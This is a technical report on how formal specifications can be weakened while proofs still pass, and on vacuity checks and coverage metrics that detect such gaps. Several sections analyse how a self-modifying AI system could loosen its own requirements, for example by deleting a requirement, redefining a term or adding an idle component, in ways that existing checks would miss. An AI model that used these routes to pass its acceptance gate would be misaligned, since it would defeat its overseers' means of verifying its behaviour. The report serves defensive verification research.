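# Specification weakening and vacuity detection in verified systems

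## How a requirement can be weakened while every proof still checks

Formal verification means proving, in mathematics that a computer can check, that a program or circuit meets its specification, which is a formal statement of what the system must do. A successful proof establishes nothing else. If a proof fails, engineers can make it succeed by changing the system until it does what the specification requires. Somebody can also make it succeed by changing the specification until it requires no more than the system already does, which is called specification weakening.

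Vacuity detection grew out of a related worry, that a specification may pass even though part of it plays no role in the result. This is called a vacuous pass. *Vacuity in Testing* gives the usual example, "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A circuit that never receives a request satisfies this requirement whether or not it ever issues a grant. Ball and Kupferman, who wrote the paper, cite an early industrial estimate that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design.

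Proofs used to take so much work that few people outside the field had reason to care about them. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took roughly twenty person-years. *Pre-QED* (2026) contrasts this with the present, when language-model agents write machine-checked proofs, and argues that once proofs are easy to produce, the main risk moves to the statement being proved. Agents now revise specifications too, and some are self-modifiers, systems that propose and install changes to their own programs and possibly to their own specifications. Engineers designed the early checks for specifications that require too little with human authors in mind, and it is unclear whether those checks would flag a self-modifier that quietly loosened its own requirements.

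### Systems, behaviours and satisfaction

A proof is about a model, a mathematical description of the system that leaves out most of its detail. Ball and Kupferman model a circuit as input and output signals, a set of states, and functions that determine the next state and the outputs. An infinite sequence of inputs takes the model through an infinite sequence of states. That sequence of states, together with the signal values at each step, is a behaviour, which many authors call a "trace".

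Satisfaction is a statement about all behaviours at once. A program satisfies a property, as Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, defines it, if every possible execution of the program satisfies it; being right 99.99% of the time does not count. In terms of sets, let L(M) be the behaviours that the model M can produce, and L(S) the behaviours that the specification S permits. Then

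M satisfies S exactly when L(M) ⊆ L(S).

A person or a program can establish the inclusion by writing a deductive proof, which a proof checker then checks step by step. Alternatively, a model checker can explore the model's states exhaustively, looking for a behaviour outside L(S), and report success if there is none. The difference hardly matters for weakening, so "checker" can refer to both.

The model may also misdescribe the system. *Specula* (2026), a paper on agents that write models of system code, reports that AI-written models often omit important behaviours and admit states that the real system never reaches. This problem is separate from weakening, which would remain a problem even if every model were perfect.

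A procedure that takes an input, returns an output and stops allows a simpler kind of specification. The idea goes back to *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969), which attached two assertions to each piece of program text. The precondition is what the procedure may assume when called, and the postcondition is what it must guarantee when it returns. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) states the modern version for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A specification is a pair (P, Q) of precondition and postcondition, and a procedure M satisfies it when Q(x, M(x)) holds for every input x for which P(x) holds. For a procedure that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition is that the list is not empty, and the postcondition is that the result occurs in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it.

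Controllers, operating systems and network protocols never return, so what they must do is a matter of order in time. Pnueli (1977) introduced temporal logic for this purpose, and held that the prevailing notions of program correctness came down to two: invariance, where a property holds throughout the execution, and eventuality, where one thing leads in time to another. Three operators are enough here. Each applies to a statement p at some position i of a behaviour:

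- G p ("always"): p holds at position i and at every later position.
- X p ("next"): p holds at position i + 1.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds at position i or at some later position.

A behaviour satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first position. Note that F includes the present moment and sets no deadline.

### Weaker and stronger

Specification A is weaker than specification B when everything that satisfies B also satisfies A, but not the reverse. For temporal formulas, *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) describes the weaker formula as the one that permits a strictly larger set of behaviours. The weakest formula is "true", which permits every behaviour.

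The direction of the relation is easy to get wrong when a requirement has an "if" in it. Andrew (2025), in *Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications*, uses a drone as an example. The property "if the wind is high or low, the drone can land" weakens to "if the wind is low, the drone can land". The condition has become stricter, so the promise covers fewer cases. Contracts for procedures work the same way, so that a stricter precondition weakens the contract just as a looser postcondition does. If someone deletes "the result occurs in the list" from the contract of the largest-number procedure, then a procedure that ignores its input and always returns the largest integer the machine can represent will satisfy what is left. (Silva and colleagues use the word "weak" in another sense, for a single specification that permits more than one output on some input. Here "weaker" always compares two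 specifications.)

Now suppose that M satisfies S, and that S′ is weaker than S.

1. L(M) ⊆ L(S), because M satisfies S; and L(S) ⊆ L(S′), because S′ is weaker.
2. Therefore L(M) ⊆ L(S′), which means that M satisfies S′.

A weakening edit replaces a specification S with a weaker one, S′. If M satisfied S, it also satisfies S′, so a checker that receives only M and S′ has no error to report. Under Hoare's "rule of consequence", a program that ensures an assertion also ensures every assertion that follows from it. Whoever made the edit can therefore append a proof that S implies S′ to the old proof and submit the result.

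An automatic prover may run out of time on S′, because a weaker formula can be harder to reason about, but it will not find a counterexample, since none exists. Hoare pointed out that the proven contract of a subroutine serves as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls it. If that contract is weakened, the subroutine still passes, but a caller may now fail, either because it relied on the lost part of the postcondition or because it cannot establish the stricter precondition. This gives internal contracts some protection against weakening. Requirements at the outer edge of a system lack that protection because no further proof depends on them, even though people do.

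### A controller and four edits

Consider the controller of some machine with moving parts. At any step it may receive a signal, stop. It keeps a variable, mode, and its program enters the mode "stopped" one step after each stop signal. The program also contains an internal flag, fault, which it never raises. The specification includes a definition,

halt: mode = stopped

and a requirement,

R: G(stop implies X halt).

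R requires that whenever a stop signal is present at one step, the controller is halted at the next. The controller satisfies R. Each of the following edits changes only the specification.

| Edit | Requirement after the edit | What a later program could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add a dead condition | G((stop and fault) implies X halt) | Ignore every stop signal, as long as fault stays down |
| 2. Loosen the deadline | G(stop implies F halt) | Halt after any finite delay |
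| 3. Delete R | None | Anything that the other requirements permit |
| 4. Redefine "halt" as mode = stopped or mode = paused | G(stop implies X halt), text unchanged | Pause after a stop signal and never stop |

Edit 1, like the drone example, adds a condition on the "if" side. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) describes this as one of two general ways to weaken an invariant; the other is to add acceptable outcomes on the "then" side. In this program the flag never goes up, so "stop and fault" is never true, and the edited requirement would hold whatever the controller did about stop signals. Someone who read only the formula could easily take it for a reasonable rule about emergencies.

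Edit 2 changes a single letter. It weakens the requirement by a theorem in Lamport's book, which states that if P at one step always brings Q at the next, then P always leads to Q. The converse fails because Q may arrive later. R is a safety property, which in Lamport's terms concerns what the program is allowed to do, and any behaviour that breaks it does so at a definite step, when the mode is not "stopped" one step after a stop signal. The edit turns it into a liveness property, which concerns what must eventually happen. No finite observation can refute the edited version, because the halt might still come. Because F includes the present, a controller that is already halted when the signal arrives, and starts moving at the very next step, also meets the new requirement for that signal.

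Edit 3 amounts to replacing R with "true". Georgescu and colleagues, who study how to repair specifications automatically after the environment has done something unexpected, note that replacing everything with "true" meets all their formal conditions for a repair. They call this solution trivial and uninformative. They therefore rank candidate repairs explicitly, since the logic of satisfaction gives no reason to reject the trivial one.

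Edit 4 is the least conspicuous because the text of R does not change. But R's meaning depends on the definition of "halt", and once a second mode counts as halting, the "then" side of R allows an extra outcome. Lamport warns of a similar problem in a section on refinement, where one proves that a detailed program implements an abstract one by stating how the variables of the two programs correspond. He insists that this mapping needs as much scrutiny as the abstract program itself. His extreme example is an algorithm for mutual exclusion, meaning that at most one process at a time may enter its critical section. It correctly "implements" another such algorithm under a mapping that places every process outside its critical section forever, so the proof is valid but the result is worthless. *Vero* (2026), a test of AI agents on verified software, reports a milder, related effect, in which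 agents sometimes proved more when they could choose the implementation their proofs were about than when it was fixed.

The edited requirements cannot all be ranked by logical strength. A controller that ignores stop signals while fault is down satisfies the requirement after Edit 1 but violates those after Edits 2 and 4. A controller that pauses forever satisfies the requirement after Edit 4 but not after Edit 2, and the reverse is true of one that halts late. Logically, we can say only that each edited requirement is weaker than R and stronger than no requirement at all. Whether a late halt is worse than an endless pause depends on the machine.

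R was also never a complete account of good behaviour. A permanently stopped controller satisfies it, just as a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties, as Lamport points out. He holds that the accuracy of a specification, or whether it means what we want it to mean, cannot be formally defined because our desires have no formal definition. However, we can formally define what it means for a specification to be weaker than before.

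### Two valid proofs and a late halt

A weakening edit does not change the system's behaviour. Immediately after Edit 2, the controller still halts one step after every stop signal, so one might reasonably ask what harm the edit has done.

The harm comes with the next change. Suppose a new version of the program halts 1,000 steps late. If a step lasts ten milliseconds, the machine now runs on for about ten seconds after the signal. Under R, a checker would reject this program at once and could exhibit the offending behaviour: a stop signal at one step, a mode other than "stopped" at the next. Under the edited requirement the program is correct, because it does halt eventually. So the gate that guards the system has accepted two changes, each with a valid proof:

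1. The program stays the same and the specification becomes weaker. The proof goes through because weakening always passes.
2. The specification stays the same and the program becomes worse. The proof goes through because the program meets the specification then in force.

Neither proof contains a mistake. If the two changes had arrived in the opposite order, the late program would have failed against R. In this order, a reviewer also can't see both halves of the problem in either change alone, because the first has no observable effect on the running machine and the second doesn't change the list of requirements.

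One benefit of verification, according to Hoare, is that when a program needs modification, it is always valid to replace a subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. This principle is sound, but its value depends entirely on the criterion.

A thin specification has let a buggy program verify in a real system, though only as a demonstration. The specification of IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny, did not require each client request to take effect exactly once, although the implementation was written to ensure this. Fonseca and colleagues, whose study Silva and colleagues recount, wrote a small patch that disabled the removal of duplicate requests. The patch introduced a bug, but the system still verified. Nobody had to weaken the specification first, because the gap was already there. A self-modifying system whose specification had no such gap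 would have to create one.

The process can continue past two steps. Because "weaker than" is transitive, any chain of accepted weakening edits amounts to a single large one, so a series of edits that each look modest can reduce a requirement to "true".

### Where the specification sits

The acceptance gate is the procedure that decides whether to accept a system's proposed change to itself. The trusted base is the set of files, definitions, axioms and tools that the system cannot change. How easily the specification can be weakened depends on whether it is in the trusted base and, if it isn't, on what the gate compares it with.

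A system may be unable to change its specification at all. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents rewrite their own proof workflow from one generation to the next, including the logic that adapts the workflow, inside a workspace surrounded by a fixed runtime. Whatever an agent changes there, only Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, determines whether a problem counts as solved. Under such an arrangement, the controller could not propose any of the four edits, provided that it could change neither the text of R nor the definition of "halt".

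The drawback is that mistakes in the specification remain uncorrected. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports at least two statements that were unprovable because an agent had earlier written false internal specifications. Work on them could proceed only after a revised policy let the agent correct specifications it had written. In one case, it replaced a precondition that kept a certain value below 2^52 with a much tighter one that held where the program used the lemma. By the definitions above, this is a weakening edit, since a lemma with a stricter precondition covers fewer cases, but it was clearly right because the original lemma was false. The project kept the executable code, the public interface contracts and the trusted library fixed throughout, so the agent could weaken its own internal specifications but not the guarantees made to users.

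A specification may instead be editable, with the gate checking the code against only the current version. *OSFoundry* (2026), a system in which agents build and extend operating systems, works this way. A refinement agent revises the blueprint when requirements change or a review exposes a missing constraint, and the implementation agent then works until the code satisfies the current blueprint. The revisions the paper describes are sensible, and many strengthen the contracts. But a weaker blueprint is easier to satisfy, and if the gate has no other test, an agent can take the two-step route to a late halt. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-rewriting program, raises the same issue more directly, because it may rewrite its own goal.

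Another approach is to leave the specification editable and compare each new version with the old. In the training environment of *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model submits a whole program, including the specification. A separate check extracts the specification and compares it with the one the model received, to detect clauses that the model has weakened, strengthened, dropped or added. This check requires the two specifications to be the same. A more permissive implication check would require only a proof that the new specification implies the old one, so it would allow additions but reject losses. In Andrew's method for weakening properties, the engineer states a critical property in advance. The desired property may weaken as far as the system's condition requires, but it must remain at least as strong as the critical property.

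Comparison also has a drawback, because a gate that rejects every loss would have blocked the repair of the false lemma. If the gate allows exceptions, somebody has to decide which losses are acceptable.

### Deliberate and accidental weakening

People weaken specifications on purpose, often for good reasons. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* takes the idea from requirements engineering, where the original requirement can turn out to be too strict for the conditions in which a system has to work. In one of its cases, a radiation therapy machine similar to the Therac-25, the weakened requirement that the paper calls ideal is G((XrayMode and Fired) implies SpreaderIn), which requires the spreader to be in place whenever the machine is in X-ray mode and has fired. "Fired" narrows the requirement just as "fault" does in Edit 1, and the two formulas have the same shape. The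 difference is that a radiation machine does fire, while the controller never raises its fault flag.

Engineers can also write the same kind of text by accident. An engineer who writes G((stop and fault) implies X halt) may believe that the fault flag is live. Specifications can also be thin from the start, as in IronFleet, and these tend to survive review. Ball and Kupferman think a behaviour missing from the specification has probably also escaped the designer's attention, since the designer often wrote the specification.

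A mechanical check takes as input at most the old specification, the new one and the program, not the reason for the edit. It must therefore return the same answer whether a given change comes from an honest engineer or from a self-modifying system looking for an easier proof, so an alarm is only a reason for someone to investigate. Intent does matter in judging how far to trust a check's record. Engineers don't choose their mistakes to get past the check, so the share of accidental errors it has caught is a fair guide to how well it will catch future ones. That share is a worse guide when a system tries edits until one passes, because the system will end up with whichever edit the check misses, even if it has nothing like a wish to deceive.

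## Vacuity checking in IBM's hardware verification

A requirement of the form G(p implies q) holds trivially, whatever q is, if p is false in every state the system can reach. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010), Beatty and Bryant described this problem in 1994 and called it antecedent failure, after the antecedent p, the "if" side of the implication. Engineers could easily overlook it because model checkers gave them a counterexample to study when a requirement failed, but most offered no evidence when it held, as Kupferman and Vardi noted in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003).

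Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa published the first automatic vacuity check in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997). They are the source of the 20% estimate that Ball and Kupferman cite, and they added that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem". The problem could lie in the design, the specification or the environment, which is the model of whatever supplies the circuit's inputs. In the example of requests and grants, the environment is an obvious place to look, since the modelled inputs may never include a request.

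The 20% figure is one laboratory's rule of thumb for first runs, when mistakes are probably most common, so it is weak evidence about finished designs. It also reflects only honest mistakes, because nobody at IBM was trying to get a bad requirement past the check.

### Replacing a part with its strictest value

Beer and colleagues extended the idea from the "if" side of an implication to any part of a formula. A formula φ passes vacuously if it holds in the system and would still hold if some part ψ were replaced with any other formula. Testing every replacement would take infinitely many runs of the model checker. But if ψ occurs only once in φ, a single extra run is enough, because it can test the replacement that makes φ hardest to satisfy.

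Which replacement that is depends on the polarity of ψ. A part has positive polarity if it stands under an even number of negations, and negative polarity if it stands under an odd number. The "if" side of an implication counts as negated once, since "p implies q" means "not p, or q". Making a positive part true more often can only help the formula to hold, so the strictest value for it is false. For a negative part the strictest value is true. The check then runs as follows:

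1. Run the model checker on φ. If φ fails, there is a counterexample to study and the question of vacuity does not arise.
2. Choose a part ψ of φ.
3. Count the negations above ψ to find its polarity.
4. Replace ψ with false if its polarity is positive, or with true if it is negative.
5. Run the model checker on the new formula. If it holds, φ would have held with anything at all in place of ψ, so φ passed vacuously. If it fails, ψ matters.

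In G(request implies F grant), the part "F grant" is positive, and replacing it with false gives G(request implies false), which means that no request ever occurs. This holds in a circuit that never receives a request, so the check raises an alarm. If requests can occur, it fails, and the model checker produces a counterexample, a behaviour that contains a request. Since the original formula holds in every behaviour, this one must also contain the grant. The formula built in step 4 is called the witness formula because, when it fails, the engineer gets a concrete run that satisfies the requirement non-vacuously.

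The 1997 method made only one replacement per formula. It accepted a restricted class of formulas, in which at most one side of each "and", "or" or "implies" counts as interesting, and it replaced the smallest interesting part. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002), point out that the extra run therefore took little computation, because a "false" deep inside a formula usually reduces the whole formula to something trivial. The same simplification meant that the method could find only gross errors, because such a drastic change nearly always makes the formula fail, even when a smaller part of it has no effect on the result.

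### Checking every part

Kupferman and Vardi removed both restrictions. Their method, which they first presented in 1999, handles the full branching-time logic CTL* and checks whether each part of a formula affects the result. But a naive implementation needs twenty extra runs of the model checker for a formula with twenty parts, and in the worst case the total work grows with the square of the formula's length.

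Purandare and Somenzi tested whether the finer check was practical and whether it found anything. They reduced the computation in two ways. First, they replaced only the smallest parts of the formula, the individual signals and comparisons. If no replacement of a small part passes, no replacement of a larger part containing it can pass either, because replacing the larger part gives a stricter formula. Second, they checked the original formula and all its witness formulas in a single pass, using the sets of states computed for one formula as bounds for the others. In most of their experiments, the whole procedure took about as long as plain model checking.

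One of their cases is a floating-point multiplier that came with VIS, the model checker they used. It takes three clock cycles to produce a result, so most of its requirements have the form "if p holds now, then q holds three steps later". The 1997 replacement turns this into "if p holds now, then false holds three steps later", which fails as soon as p occurs at all, and the IBM method accordingly reported nothing wrong. Purandare and Somenzi then made finer replacements in a requirement that valid inputs at the start of a computation go with a valid output. Of 24 replacements, 20 still passed. Reading through them turned up three things:

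- Nobody had assigned a value to one of the multiplier's main inputs, the start signal.
- An overflow could corrupt the top bit of the exponent.
- The output was always valid, so the requirement did not need its "if" side.

The first is in the environment, the second in the design, and the third in the specification, the three places IBM's engineers had named.

The check was most useful on the multiplier. In a circuit that averages the minimum and maximum of a stream of numbers, it found no error but showed that the system satisfied a stronger requirement than the one specified. It found nothing useful in the dining philosophers, a textbook problem in which neighbours at a round table share chopsticks. The requirement was that two neighbours never hold the same chopstick. The original formula expressed this in terms of each philosopher's state (thinking, holding the left chopstick, the right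 one, or both), while the model stored one bit per chopstick. The check reported vacuous passes because a shorter formula over the bits was enough. The two formulas were equivalent, so switching would have had no benefit.

Across all their experiments, they checked 588 formulas on 88 models. Of the 470 that passed, 100 (about 21%) passed vacuously. The 1997 method could handle 411 of the 588 formulas and found vacuous passes in 34, so the finer check roughly tripled the number of suspicious formulas. The alarms were spread very unevenly across designs. Of 2,880 replacements, 547 passed, and 310 of those came from five designs on which all 76 formulas had passed, so a verification report with no failures did not show that the requirements were tight.

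It is harder to say how many of the 100 formulas concealed a real problem. Purandare and Somenzi judge that most of the vacuous passes led to better verification, but they describe only a few cases in detail, including the harmless one about the philosophers. *Vacuity in practice*, a later paper by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites reports that engineers do not regard every vacuity found in real applications as a problem. It adds that, under some definitions of vacuity, a user may wait a long time for results of no interest. Shoham Ben-David was also an author of the 1997 paper. IBM's "always" seems to have been true of a coarse check that caught gross errors, and to have stopped being true as the checks became finer. An acceptance gate that rejected every edit with a vacuity alarm would reject some harmless edits.

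### Parts that occur more than once

The polarity argument breaks down when the same part occurs twice with opposite polarities. Armoni and colleagues took up this problem in 2003, and Gurfinkel and Chechik set out their argument with an example in branching-time logic, where the letter A in front of an operator means "whichever way the system continues". The formula

AX p or AX not p

requires the next value of p to be the same on every continuation. Replacing p with true gives "AX true or AX false", which holds in every system, and replacing it with false gives another formula that always holds. A check that tried only these two values would report p as idle everywhere, although the formula is about nothing except p.

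If the check follows the literal definition and allows any formula as a replacement, its verdict depends on things that should not matter. Suppose the formula "AX p or AX not p" is checked on a system with a single state that loops back to itself. Every formula has one constant value there, so every replacement for p passes and p looks idle. If an unconnected component is then added, with a signal q that may go either way at the next step, "AX q or AX not q" fails and p no longer looks idle, though nothing about p has changed. The verdict can also change if the logic gains an operator for "at the previous step", even when the formula does not use it. This is a nuisance in an ordinary hardware project, but it would matter more at an acceptance gate, since a self-modifying system could get rid of an alarm by adding a component that does nothing.

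Armoni and colleagues proposed trace vacuity instead. A new signal x takes the place of ψ and may have any value at any step of any behaviour. The formula passes vacuously in ψ if it holds whatever x does, which in symbols is

∀x. φ[ψ ← x].

For linear-time formulas, such as those built from G, X and F in this report, checking trace vacuity is in the same complexity class as model checking. Gurfinkel and Chechik showed that trace vacuity is unreliable for branching-time formulas. Their own definition, bisimulation vacuity, also quantifies over all systems with equivalent behaviour. Checking it takes exponential time in general, but reduces to model checking for several common kinds of formula. All these definitions agree when a part of the formula occurs only once. In the controller's requirements "stop", "fault" and "halt" each occur once, so the simple replacement gives the right answer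 for them.

### Specifications without a system

All of these checks need a system that satisfies the specification. In some projects the specification comes first, and engineers or a synthesis program derive the system from it. For that setting, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues (2008), in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, defined a check whose only input is the specification. A formula φ is inherently vacuous if it has a part ψ such that φ is equivalent to ∀x. φ[ψ ← x]. In other words, one can put the strictest possible demand in place of ψ and lose nothing, whatever the system. Their example is

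G(busy implies F grant) and G(not busy implies F grant),

which mentions "busy" twice and is equivalent to G F grant.

Another natural definition is that a formula is inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously, perhaps because of different parts in different systems. Fisman and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent. If each part of φ matters in some system that satisfies φ, these systems can be combined into one that may start out as any of them. The combined system satisfies φ, and every part of φ matters in it, so it does not satisfy φ vacuously. Hence if every system that satisfies φ does so vacuously, there is a single part of φ that does not matter in any of them. The proof relies on systems that have more than one possible behaviour, as any realistic system does.

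Deciding the question takes about as much effort as deciding whether any system satisfies the formula. The check finds typing errors and beginners' mistakes. For example, an engineer who wants to require that an error signal, once raised, stays up might write G(error implies (error U error)), where U means "until". This formula is true of every system. The check also covers requirements that follow from the others. Fisman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a real hardware block in which 9 of 17 formulas were redundant. They do not recommend deleting everything the check finds. Requirements for two modes of operation may be equivalent to a single simpler one today and still be worth keeping separate, because a later stage of the design may refine them differently. Also, if two requirements are equivalent, each is redundant only as long as the other remains, so deleting both weakens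 the specification.

### Certora's sanity checks

Commercial tools now commonly include vacuity checks. One example is Certora's Prover, which verifies smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. Users write rules in which "require" statements give the assumptions and "assert" statements give what must then hold. By default, the Prover marks a vacuous rule as verified, although Certora's *Vacuity* calls such rules meaningless. Users must turn on the sanity checks, which have a basic and an advanced mode.

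Certora's *Checking Specifications* describes the basic check, which adds "assert false" to each rule. This is IBM's replacement in another notation, with the assertion as the positive part and false as its strictest value. If the rule still passes, no input reaches its end. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives two examples. The first is a simple rule that requires x to be both greater than 2 and less than 1. The second, which a reviewer could easily miss, makes a deposit, then a transfer, and asserts that the recipient's balance is now positive. Both calls use the same variable for their context, which includes the amount of money sent with the call. The deposit aborts if that amount is zero and the transfer aborts if it is not, so no run reaches the assertion.

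The basic mode also looks for trivial invariants, which hold in every conceivable state and not only in those the contract can reach. The advanced mode also flags an assertion that is true on all inputs, a "require" that excludes nothing new, and an implication whose "if" side is always false or always true, or whose "then" side is always true. Certora recommends starting with the basic mode because not every rule that the advanced mode flags is wrong. The same difficulty arose in the dining philosophers example in 2002. Certora also warns that passing the vacuity check is not a good measure of coverage, and it refers users to mutation testing, which changes the program instead of the specification.

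### The four edits

The controller from the previous section illustrates how these checks would handle weakening. Its program enters the mode "stopped" one step after every stop signal and never raises the fault flag. Suppose stop signals arrive in some behaviours, while in others none arrives and the machine keeps running. The table shows the result of replacing "halt" with false and "stop" with true in each version of the requirement.

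| Requirement | "halt" becomes false | "stop" becomes true | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: G(stop implies X halt) | G(not stop): fails | G X halt: fails | No |
| Edit 1: G((stop and fault) implies X halt) | G(not (stop and fault)): holds | G(fault implies X halt): holds | Yes |
| Edit 2: G(stop implies F halt) | G(not stop): fails | G F halt: fails | No |
| Edit 3: R deleted | No formula to check | No formula to check | No |
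| Edit 4: R unchanged, "halt" redefined | G(not stop): fails | G X halt: fails | No |

Edit 1 raises an alarm because the flag never goes up, so the formula still holds when "X halt" is replaced with false. Replacing fault with true is more informative because it turns the edited requirement back into R. R still holds because the edit did not change the program, so the check reports that the new condition has no effect on whether the formula holds. For any edit that only adds a condition to the "if" side, removing that condition gives a formula that holds as long as the program still meets the old requirement, so a check of every part will catch the edit when somebody makes it.

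Edit 2 replaces one operator with another, so it adds no part that a check could remove. Both "stop" and "halt" still affect whether the formula holds: G(not stop) fails once a stop signal arrives, and G F halt fails on a run without a stop signal. Purandare and Somenzi suggest extending the check to strengthen operators as well as parts, which would help here. Replacing F with X would restore R, and the check would raise an alarm because R holds. But it would also raise an alarm about every legitimate "eventually" requirement on a system that happens to respond at the next step. The alarm would also disappear once the controller began to halt 1,000 steps late, because R would then fail.

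Edit 3 deletes R, so a vacuity check has nothing to examine. If somebody had instead rewritten R as a formula that is always true, like the one about the error signal, the check would have flagged it. Deleting R is therefore safer for anyone who wants to avoid an alarm.

Whether the check catches Edit 4 depends on how the checker treats definitions. If it treats "halt" as a single signal, as in the table, it gives the same answers as for R and misses the edit. If it first expands "halt" into "mode = stopped or mode = paused" and tests each alternative, then replacing "mode = paused" with false restores R, which holds, so the check reports the new alternative as idle. The 24 replacements in the multiplier must have come from such an expansion, since the requirement has only four named parts.

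The inherent vacuity check does not flag Edit 1. A different controller could raise fault from time to time, halt if a stop signal coincides with the flag, and ignore all other stop signals. This controller satisfies the edited requirement, and every part of the requirement matters in it, so the formula is not inherently vacuous. The check would detect a problem only if the specification also contained G(not fault), which whoever added the condition has no reason to include. Fisman and colleagues also offer a looser variant, which flags any formula that could be strengthened and still be satisfied by some system. It flags Edit 1, but it also flags R, because a permanently halted controller satisfies the stronger formula G X halt.

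Certora's basic check can miss Edit 1 too. The Prover can start a rule in any state, including states that no execution reaches. If fault is an ordinary stored variable, it is set in some of those states. If a rule requires stop and fault, runs one step and asserts "halt", the Prover therefore has cases to check and gives no warning, unless the rule also assumes that fault stays unset.

The imaginary controller is also a problem for the ordinary vacuity check. Suppose a self-modifier submits Edit 1 and this controller as a single change. The checker receives the new program and the new requirement. Every replacement fails, so the checker raises no alarm, although the machine now ignores nearly every stop signal. A new program that sometimes stops and sometimes pauses would get Edit 4 past the check in the same way, even with the definition expanded.

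Fisman and colleagues remark that it makes no sense to model check a weaker formula than the one that has just passed, since the weaker one is bound to hold. That is true for an engineer who wants to improve a specification, and it explains why vacuity checks on a system only try stronger formulas. These checks find parts of a requirement that do not affect whether the current program satisfies it. They cannot show that a requirement has been weakened, because that would mean comparing it with the earlier version, which is not part of the check's input.

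## Testing a specification by changing the system it describes

A vacuity check keeps the system fixed and tests stricter formulas on it. An engineer can instead keep the specification fixed and deliberately break the system. If the broken system still satisfies the specification, nothing in the specification depended on the part that broke. The idea comes from software testing, where a mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate change. A specification kills a mutant if the mutant violates it; otherwise the mutant survives. A specification's coverage is how much of the system's behaviour it constrains.

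Engineers who simulate circuits had long measured coverage more simply, as the fraction of the code that their test inputs execute. That measure is useless in model checking because a model checker visits every reachable state whatever the property. As Hoskote points out in *Property coverage in formal verification*, every property would therefore score 100%.

### Flipping one output in one state

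Hoskote, Kam and colleagues (1999), in *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking*, proposed a measure that does apply. Three of its ingredients are a system M, a property φ that M satisfies, and one signal q that the property is meant to check, called the observed signal. For each state s, imagine a copy of M in which q has the opposite value in s and everything else is the same, including the transitions between states. The state s is covered if φ fails on that copy. Then

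coverage = (covered reachable states ÷ reachable states) × 100%.

For several properties together, a state counts as covered if at least one of them covers it.

Suppose the controller from the earlier sections is stopped in the step right after each stop signal and runs in every other step, including the first. Hoskote counts the inputs as part of the state, so there are four reachable states: running or stopped, each with or without a stop signal. The requirement R is G(stop implies X halt), and the observed signal is "halt".

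1. In the two stopped states, "halt" is true. The controller gets there only when a stop signal was present one step earlier, so flipping "halt" to false in either state makes R fail. Both states are covered.
2. In the two running states, "halt" is false. Flipping it to true adds a halt that nobody asked for, but R does not forbid that, so it still holds. Neither state is covered.

Coverage is 2 out of 4, or 50%. The two running states are uncovered because, as mentioned earlier, a permanently stopped controller also satisfies R. Adding the requirement G(not stop implies X not halt) would cover them and raise coverage to 100%.

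Hoskote's patent on the method reports results for six signals in three circuits from a microprocessor design. Engineers had already verified all the properties.

| Circuit | Observed signal | Properties | Coverage | Verification time | Coverage time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority buffer | High-priority count | 5 | 100% | 59.28 s | 60.41 s |
| Priority buffer | Low-priority count | 5 | 99.98% | 61.37 s | 71.26 s |
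| Circular queue | Wrap bit | 5 | 60.08% | 8.3 s | 7.46 s |
| Circular queue | Full | 2 | 100% | 1.55 s | 1.52 s |
| Circular queue | Empty | 2 | 100% | 1.51 s | 1.55 s |
| Pipeline | Output | 8 | 74.36% | 3.58 s | 7.42 s |

The wrap bit, which toggles whenever a pointer passes the end of the queue, had one of the largest coverage gaps. Three additional properties did not close it. The engineers then traced inputs that led to the uncovered states and found that no property checked the bit when the write pointer wrapped during a stall. One more property brought coverage to 100%. The patent mentions no bug there.

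The bug was in the priority buffer, where only 0.02% of the states were uncovered. Nobody had written a property for low-priority entries arriving at an empty buffer. When the engineers added one, it failed because the design was wrong. The list of uncovered states was more useful than the coverage percentage, since a 99% threshold would have accepted the buffer with its bug and rejected the queue.

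### Refinements and cost

The figures in the table do not quite follow the definition. A property may require p to stay true until q becomes true. If p is still true when q first becomes true, flipping q at that point may only delay when the property is met. The definition can therefore count no state as covered, although the property is plainly about q. Hoskote's algorithm avoids this problem by treating the parts of such a formula separately.

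Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi objected in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* (2001) that the algorithm's result depends on how a formula is written, so two equivalent formulas can get different coverage. In their extreme example, "q implies q", every system satisfies the formula, but the algorithm counts every state in which q is true as covered. This matters little within a design team, but it could be exploited when coverage is used to decide acceptance. Someone could replace R with G(halt implies halt) and still get 50% for the controller, with the same two states covered. Under the original definition, coverage would drop to zero.

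Chockler and colleagues also distinguished three kinds of change. Flipping a pure output changes only what an observer sees, while flipping a signal that is part of the system's memory also redirects every transition that led to the old state, so the mutant may then behave quite differently. The third kind fixes a signal at 0 or 1 throughout. Input signals are never changed, because the environment controls them.

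Two years later, in *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, the same three researchers, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, considered mutants that leave something out, such as one branch of an "if" statement. They note that removing a branch only removes behaviours. If the original system satisfies a specification about all behaviours, L(M) ⊆ L(S), the mutant does too, so the specification cannot kill it. They suggested also checking whether the surviving mutant now passes vacuously. If it does, the specification did refer to the missing part.

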